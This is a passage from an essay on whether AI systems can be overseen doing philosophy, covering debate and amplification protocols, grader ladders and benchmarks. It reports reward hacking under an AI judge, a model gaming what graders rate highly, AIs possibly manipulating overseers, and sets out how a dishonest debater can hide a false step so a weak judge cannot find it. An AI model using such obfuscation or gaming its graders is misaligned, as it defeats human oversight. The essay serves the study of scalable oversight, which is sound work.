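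| A+ | 100 people at 100 and 100 at 20 | 12,000 | 60 |
| B | 200 people at 65 | 13,000 | 65 |
| B+ | 200 people at 65 and 200 at 5 | 14,000 | 35 |
| C | 400 people at 40 | 16,000 | 40 |

A+ differs from A only in having 100 extra people, whose lives are worth living and who take nothing from anyone else. Adding them does not seem to make things worse. B seems better than A+, because total and average well-being are both higher and everyone is equally well off. The same two steps lead from B to B+ and from B+ to C. So C seems better than A, although everyone in A is much better off than anyone in C.

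The process can be repeated, and each round can double the population as long as people keep slightly more than half their previous welfare. After ten such rounds from A, there could be 102,400 people at about 0.1, whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit gave the name "the Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that such a population is better than a flourishing one.

The argument assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive, meaning that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Parfit said only that A+ is not worse than A. The difference matters if some populations are incomparable, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good. One round then shows that B is not worse than A, and the next shows that C is not worse than B, but C could still be worse than A. A worker who checked only one round would miss this, but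 a worker who checked the inference joining the rounds would catch it if everyone used the same wording.

With the stronger wording, four claims cannot all be true:

- Adding people whose lives are worth living, at no cost to anyone, leaves a population at least as good as before.
- Making everyone equal while raising both the total and the average makes a population better.
- "At least as good as" is transitive.
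- A is better than the population after ten rounds.

The proof that these claims conflict takes only arithmetic and a few lines of logic, so workers can easily divide it up and check it. Choosing which claim to give up is harder to divide. Suppose someone rejects the first claim because they think a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above 25. The 100 extra people in A+ then contribute 100 × (20 − 25) = −500, so A+ is worse than A. But one new person in torment, at −100, contributes only −100 − 25 = −125. On this view, it would be better to create that person than the 100 people with lives worth living. A worker who looked only at the move from A to A+ would miss this consequence.

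The other options also have drawbacks. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued against transitivity, but without transitivity a ranking can be circular and leave no best option. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and in 2021 more than two dozen philosophers and economists jointly stated that a theory of population ethics need not avoid it.

A worker could read all these options in 15 minutes, since they fit on a page or two. The main difficulty is judging how bad each drawback is, because that depends on the worker's other beliefs about equality, risk and what makes a life worth living. The worker would have to judge the argument as a whole, and it is unclear whether people can do that reliably.

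### How small doubts add up

Workers could report how confident they are instead of simply approving or rejecting a step. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each of which is 99 per cent likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Each step would have to be about 99.9 per cent likely to be right for the whole argument to have a 90 per cent chance of being right. Few philosophers could honestly claim to be that sure of a judgement about a disputed case.

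The result is different if the steps depend on each other. If all 100 steps rely on the same assumption and can fail only together, the argument is 99 per cent likely to be right. If exactly one step is wrong and each is equally likely to be the one, the argument is certain to fail. A manager who received 100 reports of "99 per cent" could not tell from them which situation applied.

The ten rounds of mere addition use 20 steps. If each step independently had a 95 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all 20 hold would be about 36 per cent. But the steps apply only two principles. If each principle either holds everywhere or fails everywhere, and the two are independent, the chance is 0.95², or about 90 per cent. The actual chance may be between these two figures, since a principle might hold for well-off populations and fail for poor ones.

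Because the four claims conflict, at least one must be false, so their chances of being false must add up to at least 100 per cent. If four isolated workers are each 95 per cent confident in one claim, the chances of being false that they assign add up to only 20 per cent. To be consistent, their confidence can average no more than 75 per cent, although each may have judged their own claim as well as anyone could. Someone has to tell them about the conflict and ask again, and then they are no longer doing a local check.

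### Debates with no last round

Reconsidering one claim can create new conflicts with others. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai compares philosophy to an endless debate in which people answer each argument with a counterargument, and perhaps no fixed number of rounds could settle every question. He uses complexity classes, which group problems by the resources a computer needs to solve or check them, to contrast philosophy with mathematics.

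A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Dai says mathematics is like this because a proof ends the dispute, perhaps after a couple more rounds of finding and repairing mistakes. Other questions are more like asking whether White can force a win in a board game. White needs a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another good move, and so on. Each exchange of moves is like a round of debate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that if the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, again no faster than a fixed power, debates can settle exactly the problems in a larger class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though possibly an enormous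 amount of time.

The lack of a fixed number of rounds is therefore not fatal in itself, because longer questions can have longer debates. Dai's comparison with a machine that may revise its output indefinitely is more worrying. Suppose such a machine has to determine whether a program will ever stop. It prints "no", starts running the program, and changes its answer to "yes" if the program stops. It always ends up with the right answer after at most one revision, but a person who reads "no" can't tell whether it is final. A commenter on Dai's post mentions that the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief lasted about 2,300 years before Gettier's counterexamples, though historians doubt that it was so widely accepted. Someone who checked every step of an argument for it in 1962 might have found nothing wrong.

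Another commenter suggested a milder description, "philosophy as weakly verifiable argumentation". Mathematicians reason using a small set of steps that everyone accepts. Philosophers work on questions for which nobody has found such a set, so someone may object to any step, and someone else may object to that objection. Philosophers can still make progress if they have a good way to predict which arguments will hold up. A question becomes part of mathematics when people agree on axioms for it, and part of a science when they agree on how to test claims about it.

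This description seems closer to the truth. Dai infers that philosophy must be at least as complex as any problem it could solve, but one reader objected that philosophers need only work out how to solve such problems, which may be easier than solving them all. Philosophers also settle some questions. For example, few now think that justified true belief is enough for knowledge, even though nobody can prove that no further objection will appear. That level of reliability could be enough for amplification, but approving each step separately would not provide it.

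### Flaws that neither debater can find

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, a method of training AI in which two systems argue and a weaker judge decides who has won. One debater divides an argument into parts, the other picks a part to dispute, and they repeat this until the judge can settle what remains, as with the single pixel in Christiano's game. If they halve the argument each time, they can reduce a million steps to one in 20 rounds.

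*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. A critic says one function returns the wrong value. The change's author traces the calculation, the critic disputes a call to a software library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the installed version is different. The judge then only has to look up the version number.

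*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides some evidence that debate helps. Researchers trained a language model on mathematics problems and used another language model as the judge. When they trained the model alone, the judge's scores kept rising, but the model's accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training by debate reduced this problem. However, the researchers could measure accuracy because the mathematics problems had known answers, which philosophical questions rarely have.

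With suitable rules, debaters can also expose some faults that no single claim contains, so that a judge can check them. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano describe tests of debate with human participants in *Debate update* (2020). Dishonest debaters sometimes made a series of true statements that together suggested something false. The researchers added a question to each round about which answer the statements best supported, so that the honest debater could dispute the inference. Other debaters changed the meaning of a word halfway through. The remedy was to question a saved copy of the debater, which did not know which branch the debate had followed.

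The researchers could not fix a third problem, which they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater presents a long argument with a few false steps, and both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither knows where the false steps are. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test can show that a number this long has factors without finding any of them, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A dishonest debater can deny that RSA-2048 has factors by choosing some number X and claiming that there are none below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without finding a factor.

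Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would cause real trouble, because the honest debater could explain why factors are hard to find. But they also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. A dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about 50 per cent likely to be true, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater defends each in the same way, which produces four claims, then eight, with only one false each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the false one.

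Honest arguments can look very similar. In the physics debates, one honest argument had around 30 claims before the debaters had expanded half of the tree. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a final claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano think this is probably unreasonable to expect.

Philosophers often face this problem even when nobody is being dishonest. Suppose someone argues that every choice has causes outside the chooser's control, that nobody is to blame for a choice with such causes, and that therefore nobody is to blame for anything. Many people are sure the conclusion is false but unsure which premise to reject. Philosophers who reject the conclusion also disagree about this. Some deny that every choice has such causes, and others deny that such causes remove blame. If the best critics can't agree on where the mistake is, a judge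 can't rely on them to point to it. Defenders of the argument can also say that nobody has found the mistake because there isn't one.

The problem affects amplification too. In a comment on the post, Barnes says that a tree could include subquestions the model cannot answer. People cannot always tell such a tree from a sound one unless they unpack all of it. The earlier PSPACE result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, Barnes and Christiano think judges can trust only conclusions in MA, a much smaller class of problems for which someone can write out the whole proof and a checker, who may make random choices, can verify it quickly. People can still check a long argument one step at a time, but they have to check nearly all the steps.

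### Betting on where the mistake is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to reduce this problem. The prover, Alice, defends an answer. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and does not have to find her mistake.

1. Alice answers the question. Bob gives a probability that the true answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
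3. Bob gives probabilities for the possible combinations of answers to the subclaims.
4. The rules compare these with Bob's earlier probability. If they imply a different figure, and Alice named the right direction, she gains points in proportion to the difference. If she named the wrong direction, she loses points.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim.
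6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly, and the rules compare Bob's probability with the human's answer.

The points at stake grow each round. An honest Alice can therefore recover any earlier losses when Bob finally contradicts himself or the judge.

Suppose Alice hides one false claim among ten, and neither she nor Bob can tell which it is. Bob says that exactly one claim is false and gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by about one point. Alice earns almost nothing, because she can't locate the flaw any better than Bob can. Bob also has to state how the claims depend on each other. If he treated them as independent, his figures would imply a 35 per cent chance that all ten were true.

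Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find good enough probabilities, on average over the questions, with not much more computing power than Alice. But the computing power he needs rises very quickly with the number of subclaims, q, because it includes a factor of 2³ᵠ. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can divide each claim into only a few parts.

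An honest Alice also needs a stable argument. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the verdict on the main claim may change with a probability of at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. For example, suppose a claim depends on what most studies found, and two-thirds of them support it. To reverse the verdict, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong, so ρ = 4. If a claim depends on all of 100 steps, an error in any one of them reverses it, so ρ = 100. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which caused an error in the main theorem. The corrected version limits how often each subclaim is wrong, whatever the others are.)

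If Alice's argument is correct but unstable, Bob can still beat her by giving low probabilities to many subclaims. The protocol then doesn't help with that question, but it doesn't reward her for a false answer either.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Bob can object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or he can pick one of her subclaims at random, favouring those that matter more. If she is lying about the main claim, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim in each round. With 99 subclaims at each of five levels, checking everything would mean judging about 9.5 billion final claims. If ρ = 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching her in a single debate, so a few thousand debates would probably be enough. Unlike the earlier protocol,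 this one works for each question and not just on average. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking people questions.

These guarantees are mathematical, and trained models may not behave as the theory predicts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with the prover-estimator protocol on tasks with checkable answers. They report that the incentives went wrong even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

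### Whether philosophical arguments are stable

Some philosophical arguments easily meet the stability requirement, and counterexamples are the best case. If one story refutes a general analysis of knowledge, the verdict depends only on that story, so ρ = 1 however many other stories fit the analysis. Short deductive arguments do not need a special protocol, because a judge can check every premise. Each premise is essential, so an argument with four premises has ρ = 4 and random checking saves nothing.

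Long deductive arguments do not meet the requirement. Barnes pointed out in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that the requirement excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition technically allows such arguments, but they take as much work as checking everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could provide machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use the protocol for uncertain evidence. This would work for the proof that the four claims about population conflict, but not for a long chain of disputed moral judgements, which can't become a formal proof until people agree on its premises.

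Philosophers also argue from several considerations, none of them decisive. If six out of nine considerations support a conclusion and a majority is enough, two of the six would have to be wrong to reverse it, so ρ = 3. But Li and colleagues assume that everyone accepts a simple rule at the start for combining the answers, and that the rule gives the right result when the answers are right. Philosophers often disagree about how to combine considerations. Some would let one strong counterexample outweigh eight supporting cases, while others would keep an attractive theory and reject the counterexample. Majority voting is also a bad rule if the six considerations are really the same one in different words, as in the circular argument about people who are badly off. Brown-Cohen and Irving similarly question whether a human judge given three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

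The proofs also represent human judgement as an oracle, a fixed function that returns one answer to each question. This suits philosophy less well than it suits the software library, whose version number doesn't depend on the judge's other beliefs. In reflective equilibrium, a person may judge A better than C, then change their mind after hearing the mere addition argument. The designers could include the relevant background in each question, but by Quine's account this might be a large cluster of beliefs, and the judge could no longer check the claim in isolation.

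A judge with the wrong background beliefs would also approve the wrong steps. A commenter on *Debate update* argued that "Wrong beliefs come in sets" and that people use some of them to excuse the contradictions that others create. Another commenter replied that people on the other side could say the same. When someone asked what would happen if human judges were systematically biased, Irving answered that this could make the underlying computation unsafe even if the debaters followed the protocol perfectly. He called this bias a big issue and hoped that other protocols might resist some kinds of systematic error.

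## Whether a judge can recognise better philosophy than it can write

A judge who can't trust checks on separate steps can still read a whole argument and say how good it is. People often do this with work they could not have produced. A student can tell that Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* is far better than their own essay on population ethics. If recognising good philosophy is generally easier than writing it, developers could train AI systems on such verdicts until the systems surpassed their judges, without dividing any argument into steps.

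Two proposals for doing this appear in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Its author, Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He places current models above most undergraduates in philosophy but below doctoral students.

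### A ladder of graders

In the first proposal, human philosophers design tests and grade AI systems on them, and developers modify the systems to earn better grades. If philosophers can assess work somewhat above their own level, this should produce a system somewhat better than most of them. That system grades the next generation, the best system of that generation grades the one after, and so on. The graders mark the quality of the reasoning, so a utilitarian should give high marks to an excellent defence of Kant. A conclusion counts against a system only when it is so wrong that the reasoning behind it must be bad, as with an argument that the earth is flat.

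Every grader on the ladder must therefore be able to tell better from worse among philosophers who surpass them. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people can do this, since they recognise Parfit's quality more easily than they match it. He adds that it would be a bit surprising if this pattern stopped abruptly at some higher level. But people who read Parfit today already know how highly other philosophers regard him. He is also a favourable example because he wrote clearly and invented memorable cases. Any great philosophy that its readers failed to recognise is missing from such examples, because nobody knows to cite it.

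Even a skilled judge becomes less reliable when someone searches for the arguments it grades highest. Suppose a grade is the sum of an argument's true quality and the grader's error, and the two are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. Given two arguments at random, this grader picks the better one 75 per cent of the time. If the developers generate 1,000 arguments and keep the one with the highest grade, its grade will on average be about 4.6 units above the mean, where one unit is the standard deviation of quality, and half of that lead will be error in its favour.

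The winner is still much better than a typical argument, so the first round might work. That is less likely if the grader occasionally makes huge errors, perhaps because the grader always overrates one style of writing. A wider search then mostly finds more of that style, and the system that has learned it becomes the next grader. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), has the impression that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is already very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

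Bentham's Bulldog considers another way the ladder could fail. The ideal Kantian philosopher may be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian, in which case growing competence could lead in several directions and never converge on the truth. He replies that in biology, enough competence lets a person see that the theory of evolution is true, and philosophy may be similar. He also suggests training several different AIs as graders and trusting the conclusions on which they converge. Convergence would be impressive among systems with separate origins, but graders that learned from the same published philosophy and the same few philosophers might agree because they share a mistake. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought, doubted that this sort of repeated self-evaluation works as well as the plan requires.

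### Choosing a method by its record elsewhere

The second proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, adds an outside test. Developers train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One system might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases and another on intuitions about general principles. They might also differ in how much fit with the data they would give up for a simpler theory. The developers test which constitution does best in subjects where they can check the answers, such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They then ask the system that did best philosophical questions and trust its answers. Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan, and suggests combining the views of several of the best systems to limit the damage from any one constitution's quirks.

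Shulman's plan works only if the best methods in checkable subjects are also the best methods in philosophy. This is plausible for many habits of good thinking. Someone who notices ambiguities and is rarely overconfident will probably do better at both. But a test can separate two constitutions only if they lead to different answers. Faced with the mere addition argument, one system might give up a general principle to reject the Repugnant Conclusion, while another might keep the principles and accept the conclusion. If the rule on which their constitutions differ applies only to moral intuitions, both systems will prove the same theorems and make the same forecasts, so they will score the same. If the rule covers intuitions of every kind, one system might score higher, but to rely on that result the developers would have to assume that intuitions about value deserve trust for the same reasons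 as intuitions about numbers.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that nobody may be able to reach the right moral view without the right starting intuitions, but hopes that superintelligent systems would lack common human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because one cannot picture it. However, some philosophers think this bias explains why people resist the Repugnant Conclusion, and others disagree. A developer who trains a system not to have this bias therefore takes a side in a dispute that the system was supposed to settle.

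### Philosophy that only looks good

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Wei Dai compared AI philosophy with the trouble image generators then had with hands. They could produce beautiful landscapes, but sometimes drew hands with six fingers or two thumbs. Dai thought developers would eventually fix this, because anyone can recognise a bad hand, the anatomy is well understood, and photographers can supply more examples. Philosophy is difficult for some of the same reasons as hands, including a shortage of good examples and a lot of unhelpful material under the same label, but it has none of these advantages. In particular, nobody can quickly tell whether a system's philosophy is improving.

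One commenter suggested that the landscapes might be just as bad as the hands, and that people are less likely to notice errors in them. Others disputed this about images, but a philosophical judge could similarly notice some kinds of mistakes and miss others. A system trained on the judge's verdicts would improve wherever the judge notices mistakes, and might get worse everywhere else.

Image generators did get much better at drawing hands. Dai later added that three leading models of the time counted ten fingers in a picture that showed eight, and a fourth counted twelve. The systems that draw hands may differ from those that count fingers, so the comparison is not direct, but it is a reason to doubt that AI systems always learn to recognise something before they can produce it.

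Another commenter replied that Dai was describing one case of a general training problem. Human ratings reward whatever looks good to the raters, in philosophy or in economic policy, so the commenter thought researchers should work on accurate training in general. The commenter also expected people to notice if their AIs were bad at philosophy and refuse to give them power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Dai answered that people can probably recover from bad economic policies. He was more worried that people might use future technology to lock in their current values, or that AIs would persuade them with bad philosophical arguments they did not know how to resist.

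The commenter seems right about the mechanism, but this is less reassuring in philosophy because researchers could not measure whether the training had worked. They learn whether a training method rewards truth or appearance by trying it on questions with known answers, as they did when they trained models to debate mathematics problems. They could use the same method in philosophy, but they would have to infer whether it had worked from its success in other subjects. Shulman's plan depends on the same inference.

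### A standard that may be specific to humans

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes being able to do good philosophy from being disposed to do it. He starts from the idea that philosophers work out how familiar concepts apply to unfamiliar cases. AIs will often have to do this. For example, a system that tries to be honest will have to decide what honesty requires in situations no human has faced. Carlsmith wants AIs to extend such concepts in ways that humans would endorse on reflection, and calls this "human-like philosophy".

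He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability by default, since a superintelligence would know better than people do how people would extend their own ethics. It might not act on that knowledge, so he regards disposition as the main challenge. Grades alone cannot show whether a system would act on what it knows, since it may earn high marks for its philosophy and still reason differently when it makes its own decisions.

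Carlsmith also doubts that there is always a correct answer. For example, people could extend their existing moral practices in different ways and reach different verdicts on whether it is right to use pigs in medical experiments. Perhaps none of these ways is objectively correct, but people might still want AIs to use a particular one because it is their own. Teaching an AI philosophy would then be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it mathematics. If so, agreement among superintelligent systems would not show that people would endorse their conclusions, and success in physics would be little evidence of whose moral reasoning to trust.

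This view gives human judges more authority in one respect, because it makes human endorsement the standard. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if moral truth depends on people's attitudes, it should be easier for an AI to discover, because what people would care about in other circumstances is verifiable. Carlsmith's example of manipulation suggests that this could be very hard to verify. Suppose a superintelligent system needs to know whether some way of influencing a person is manipulative. It can predict that the person will approve if it explains the matter one way and object if it explains it another way. Asking the person will not settle the question, because the system would first have to decide which explanation was fair.

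Carlsmith does not think people must solve all of this before they build advanced AI. They can recognise the most dangerous behaviour, such as killing people or lying about motives, without subtle philosophy. He suggests first building AIs that avoid such behaviour, then using them to help with the finer questions. But he worries that the question of manipulation can't wait, because those first AIs could already manipulate the people working with them. His list of tools includes judges who can evaluate philosophy they could not have written. Dai replied that human evaluations do not seem safe when a superhuman system is optimising for them. He added that much of human philosophy must be wrong, given how much people disagree. Developers would have to choose between imposing their own tradition on everyone and somehow reproducing the whole range of traditions, and he finds neither acceptable.

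### Tests of philosophical judgement

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tried to measure how well AI models judge philosophy without an answer key. They asked experts to rate arguments instead of conclusions, because people who disagree about utilitarianism may still agree that the trolley problem raises a central objection to it, and that an objection about infinite amounts of welfare is nearly irrelevant to a defence of it limited to finite cases. The experts read each critique together with the position it attacks and rated its correctness, its strength and how central its target was, among other things. Rating a short text took 5 to 15 minutes, no longer than Ought's bounded workers get, but the experts could see the whole argument.

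One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because reporting a moral belief is not making a moral claim. Another critique targets the second premise, since anyone who says that all her beliefs are true thereby endorses the moral ones. The experts rated it between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's leading models in 2025, gave the first critique 0.9 and praised its insight. That critique resembles a familiar and effective objection, and a reader has to think about what the premise means to see that it fails.

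More capable models usually judged better. On a measure of how often and how badly a model misranked critiques, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.080, while random ratings scored 0.173. The weakest models did no better than random, which is a problem for any ladder that starts with graders that are not good enough. Giving models time to reason before answering made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's score improved slightly, from 0.090 to 0.086, but Claude Sonnet 4's worsened from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train such reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that this training does not carry over to philosophy. If they are right, this is slight evidence against the assumption behind Shulman's plan.

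The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the current score is 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average. The experts do not agree perfectly, so the best achievable score is probably about 85. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines this score with tests of logical consistency and decision theory, and estimates that the highest possible result for the whole index is around 91. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, and scores had been rising steadily since late 2024.

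Models did best on questions with definite answers. Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent of the decision theory questions right. The index leaves out another 130 questions about the models' own attitudes to decision theory. A model could know what each theory recommends and still judge poorly which theory to follow.

The team has also tried something like a single rung of the ladder, in which one model writes a new critique and another grades it after seeing other critiques of the same position with their human ratings. Cooper and colleagues report that the grades are fairly accurate, although the grader has those ratings to guide it. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques in the dataset, so a model's high score largely reflects agreement with one person. According to the 2025 paper, long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong and model-written ones were disproportionately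 weak, so a model could also score well partly by recognising the style.

### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on proposals for AI safety research and found much weaker judgement. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their ratings in pairs and revised them. At first they agreed with researchers outside their pair only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement was 68 per cent among the revised judgements they held with strong confidence.

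The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these labels 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time. The researchers had the benefit of a discussion, which the models did not. The other models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten points either way, so these results cannot rank the models reliably.

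Baig and colleagues found a pattern in the mistakes. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On the latter pairs, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 percentage points. A judge of philosophy with this habit would mark down many reframings, because it would favour an essay that answers the question over one that shows why the question is confused.

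Judging a research proposal is like judging philosophy because there is no answer key and the judge has to weigh very different considerations. Baig and colleagues attribute 21 per cent of the researchers' disagreements to differences in how they valued or combined importance, tractability and novelty. Philosophers similarly disagree about how much a counterexample should count against an attractive theory. But 23 per cent of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and another 17 per cent came from someone misreading the proposal. Researchers can often settle a disagreement about a technique by trying it. A low score on TASTE is therefore only weak evidence that a model would judge philosophy badly. The ratings of philosophical arguments are more relevant, and models do much better on those.

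Neither benchmark tests whether judges can recognise work better than their own. To test this, researchers would need to measure how well people write philosophy and how well the same people judge work known to be above their level. They could give undergraduates unsigned papers that specialists had already ranked, and see how closely the students' rankings matched. They could then add papers that an AI had written to impress the students, and see whether the rankings still matched. Nobody could run this experiment on the best philosophers, because there would be no better philosopher to rank the papers.

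## What experiments on divided reasoning have found

Christiano had asked for simple, concrete tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would expect different results. The earliest experiments gave people such tasks, using puzzles and texts with known answers, so nobody had to judge the quality of the reasoning afterwards.

### Ten minutes each

Shlegeris suggested a relay in which programmers take turns at one problem, and researchers working with Ought ran it from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need some mathematics and a short program. One is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each problem would have taken someone working alone 20 to 90 minutes. In the relay, the first player worked for ten minutes and left code and notes in shared documents. Then a second player, who had seen none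 of this, took over.

The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of only 72 minutes per problem, and 15 of the relays had five players or fewer. The organisers concluded that a relay of inexperienced players was probably less efficient than one person, but they did not compare the two rigorously.

The longest relay had 41 players and made substantial progress, but its final program still had one wrong line of code. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that. One participant remembers opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts and barely having time to read it. The same participant made the most progress when someone had left a task that could be done without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players began to mark which notes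 their successors could skip, and some spent their turns tidying up.

This is what one would expect if a worker needs more time than it takes to catch up. However, a relay only loosely resembles amplification. Each player inherited everything earlier players had written, whereas a worker in a tree gets a question that somebody has already separated from the rest. The tree worker has less to read but never sees the original problem.

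### Film reviews in fragments

In 2019 Ought switched from asking participants to solve divided tasks to asking them to check divided arguments written by experts. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes the main experiment. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. One such claim was that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step.

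Each judge then saw a single step. Some read 200 characters of quotations supporting a subclaim and 200 characters of rebuttal, then decided whether the subclaim followed. Others assumed that the subclaims were true and decided whether the main claim followed. The system accepted a claim only if the judges approved every step.

Ought analysed 49 claims, of which 24 were true. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence could not tell whether it was true. With full trees, the system accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69 per cent of the time. With simpler trees that had no subclaims, it was right 65 per cent of the time, which is too close to show that the subclaims helped. Ought chose its rule for combining the judgements after seeing them. Two other rules gave 59 and 55 per cent, and a system that rejected every claim would have scored 51.

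Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and when every step has to pass, such disagreement leads a panel to reject many true claims. If a panel approved each sound step 85 per cent of the time, it would accept only 0.85⁴, or 52 per cent, of the true claims supported by four-step arguments.

Dividing the reasoning caused some of the mistakes. One false claim, that a film was about high-school activists, was supported by quotations in which Ebert called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". He meant immature people in their twenties. Anyone who read the whole review could tell this from details such as one character having finished college, but the second expert could not fit those details into 200 characters. In another review, Ebert made a film sound good by describing its scenes for a whole paragraph without a sentence of praise. The evidence was spread thinly over the text,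 like the evidence about the meaning of *qapla*, and no single quotation contained much of it.

These judges had to interpret a text, so the experiment is closer to philosophy than the relay was. But the reviews were only about a page long, and the experts who built the trees had read all of them. These experts worked for Ought and were told to choose claims that suited trees of this size. The experiment therefore tested whether isolated people can check an argument that has already been divided by someone familiar with the whole subject.

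Ought hoped that deeper trees would eventually handle arguments about whole collections of books. By 2022 it was instead teaching programmers to divide tasks among language models. A reader later asked, under researcher Owain Evans's announcement of the film-review study, what had happened to the programme and what that implied for schemes like amplification. The results imply fairly little about such schemes. One observer noted that Ought had picked tasks whose success would support a case for safety, and that failure at them would not show that factored cognition was impossible. The trees also had only two levels, with judges who often disagreed, whereas Christiano had in mind a billion workers.

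### A million moves without a mistake

Language models make much larger experiments practical. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopping place and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Leading models of 2025 could usually write out the moves for five or six disks, but almost never for more.

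Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave every move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received a general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The system repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these were signs of faulty reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without error.

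Voting did most of the work. Suppose that one answer is right with probability p, that all wrong answers agree with each other, and that the winner needs a lead of k votes. The vote is then right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

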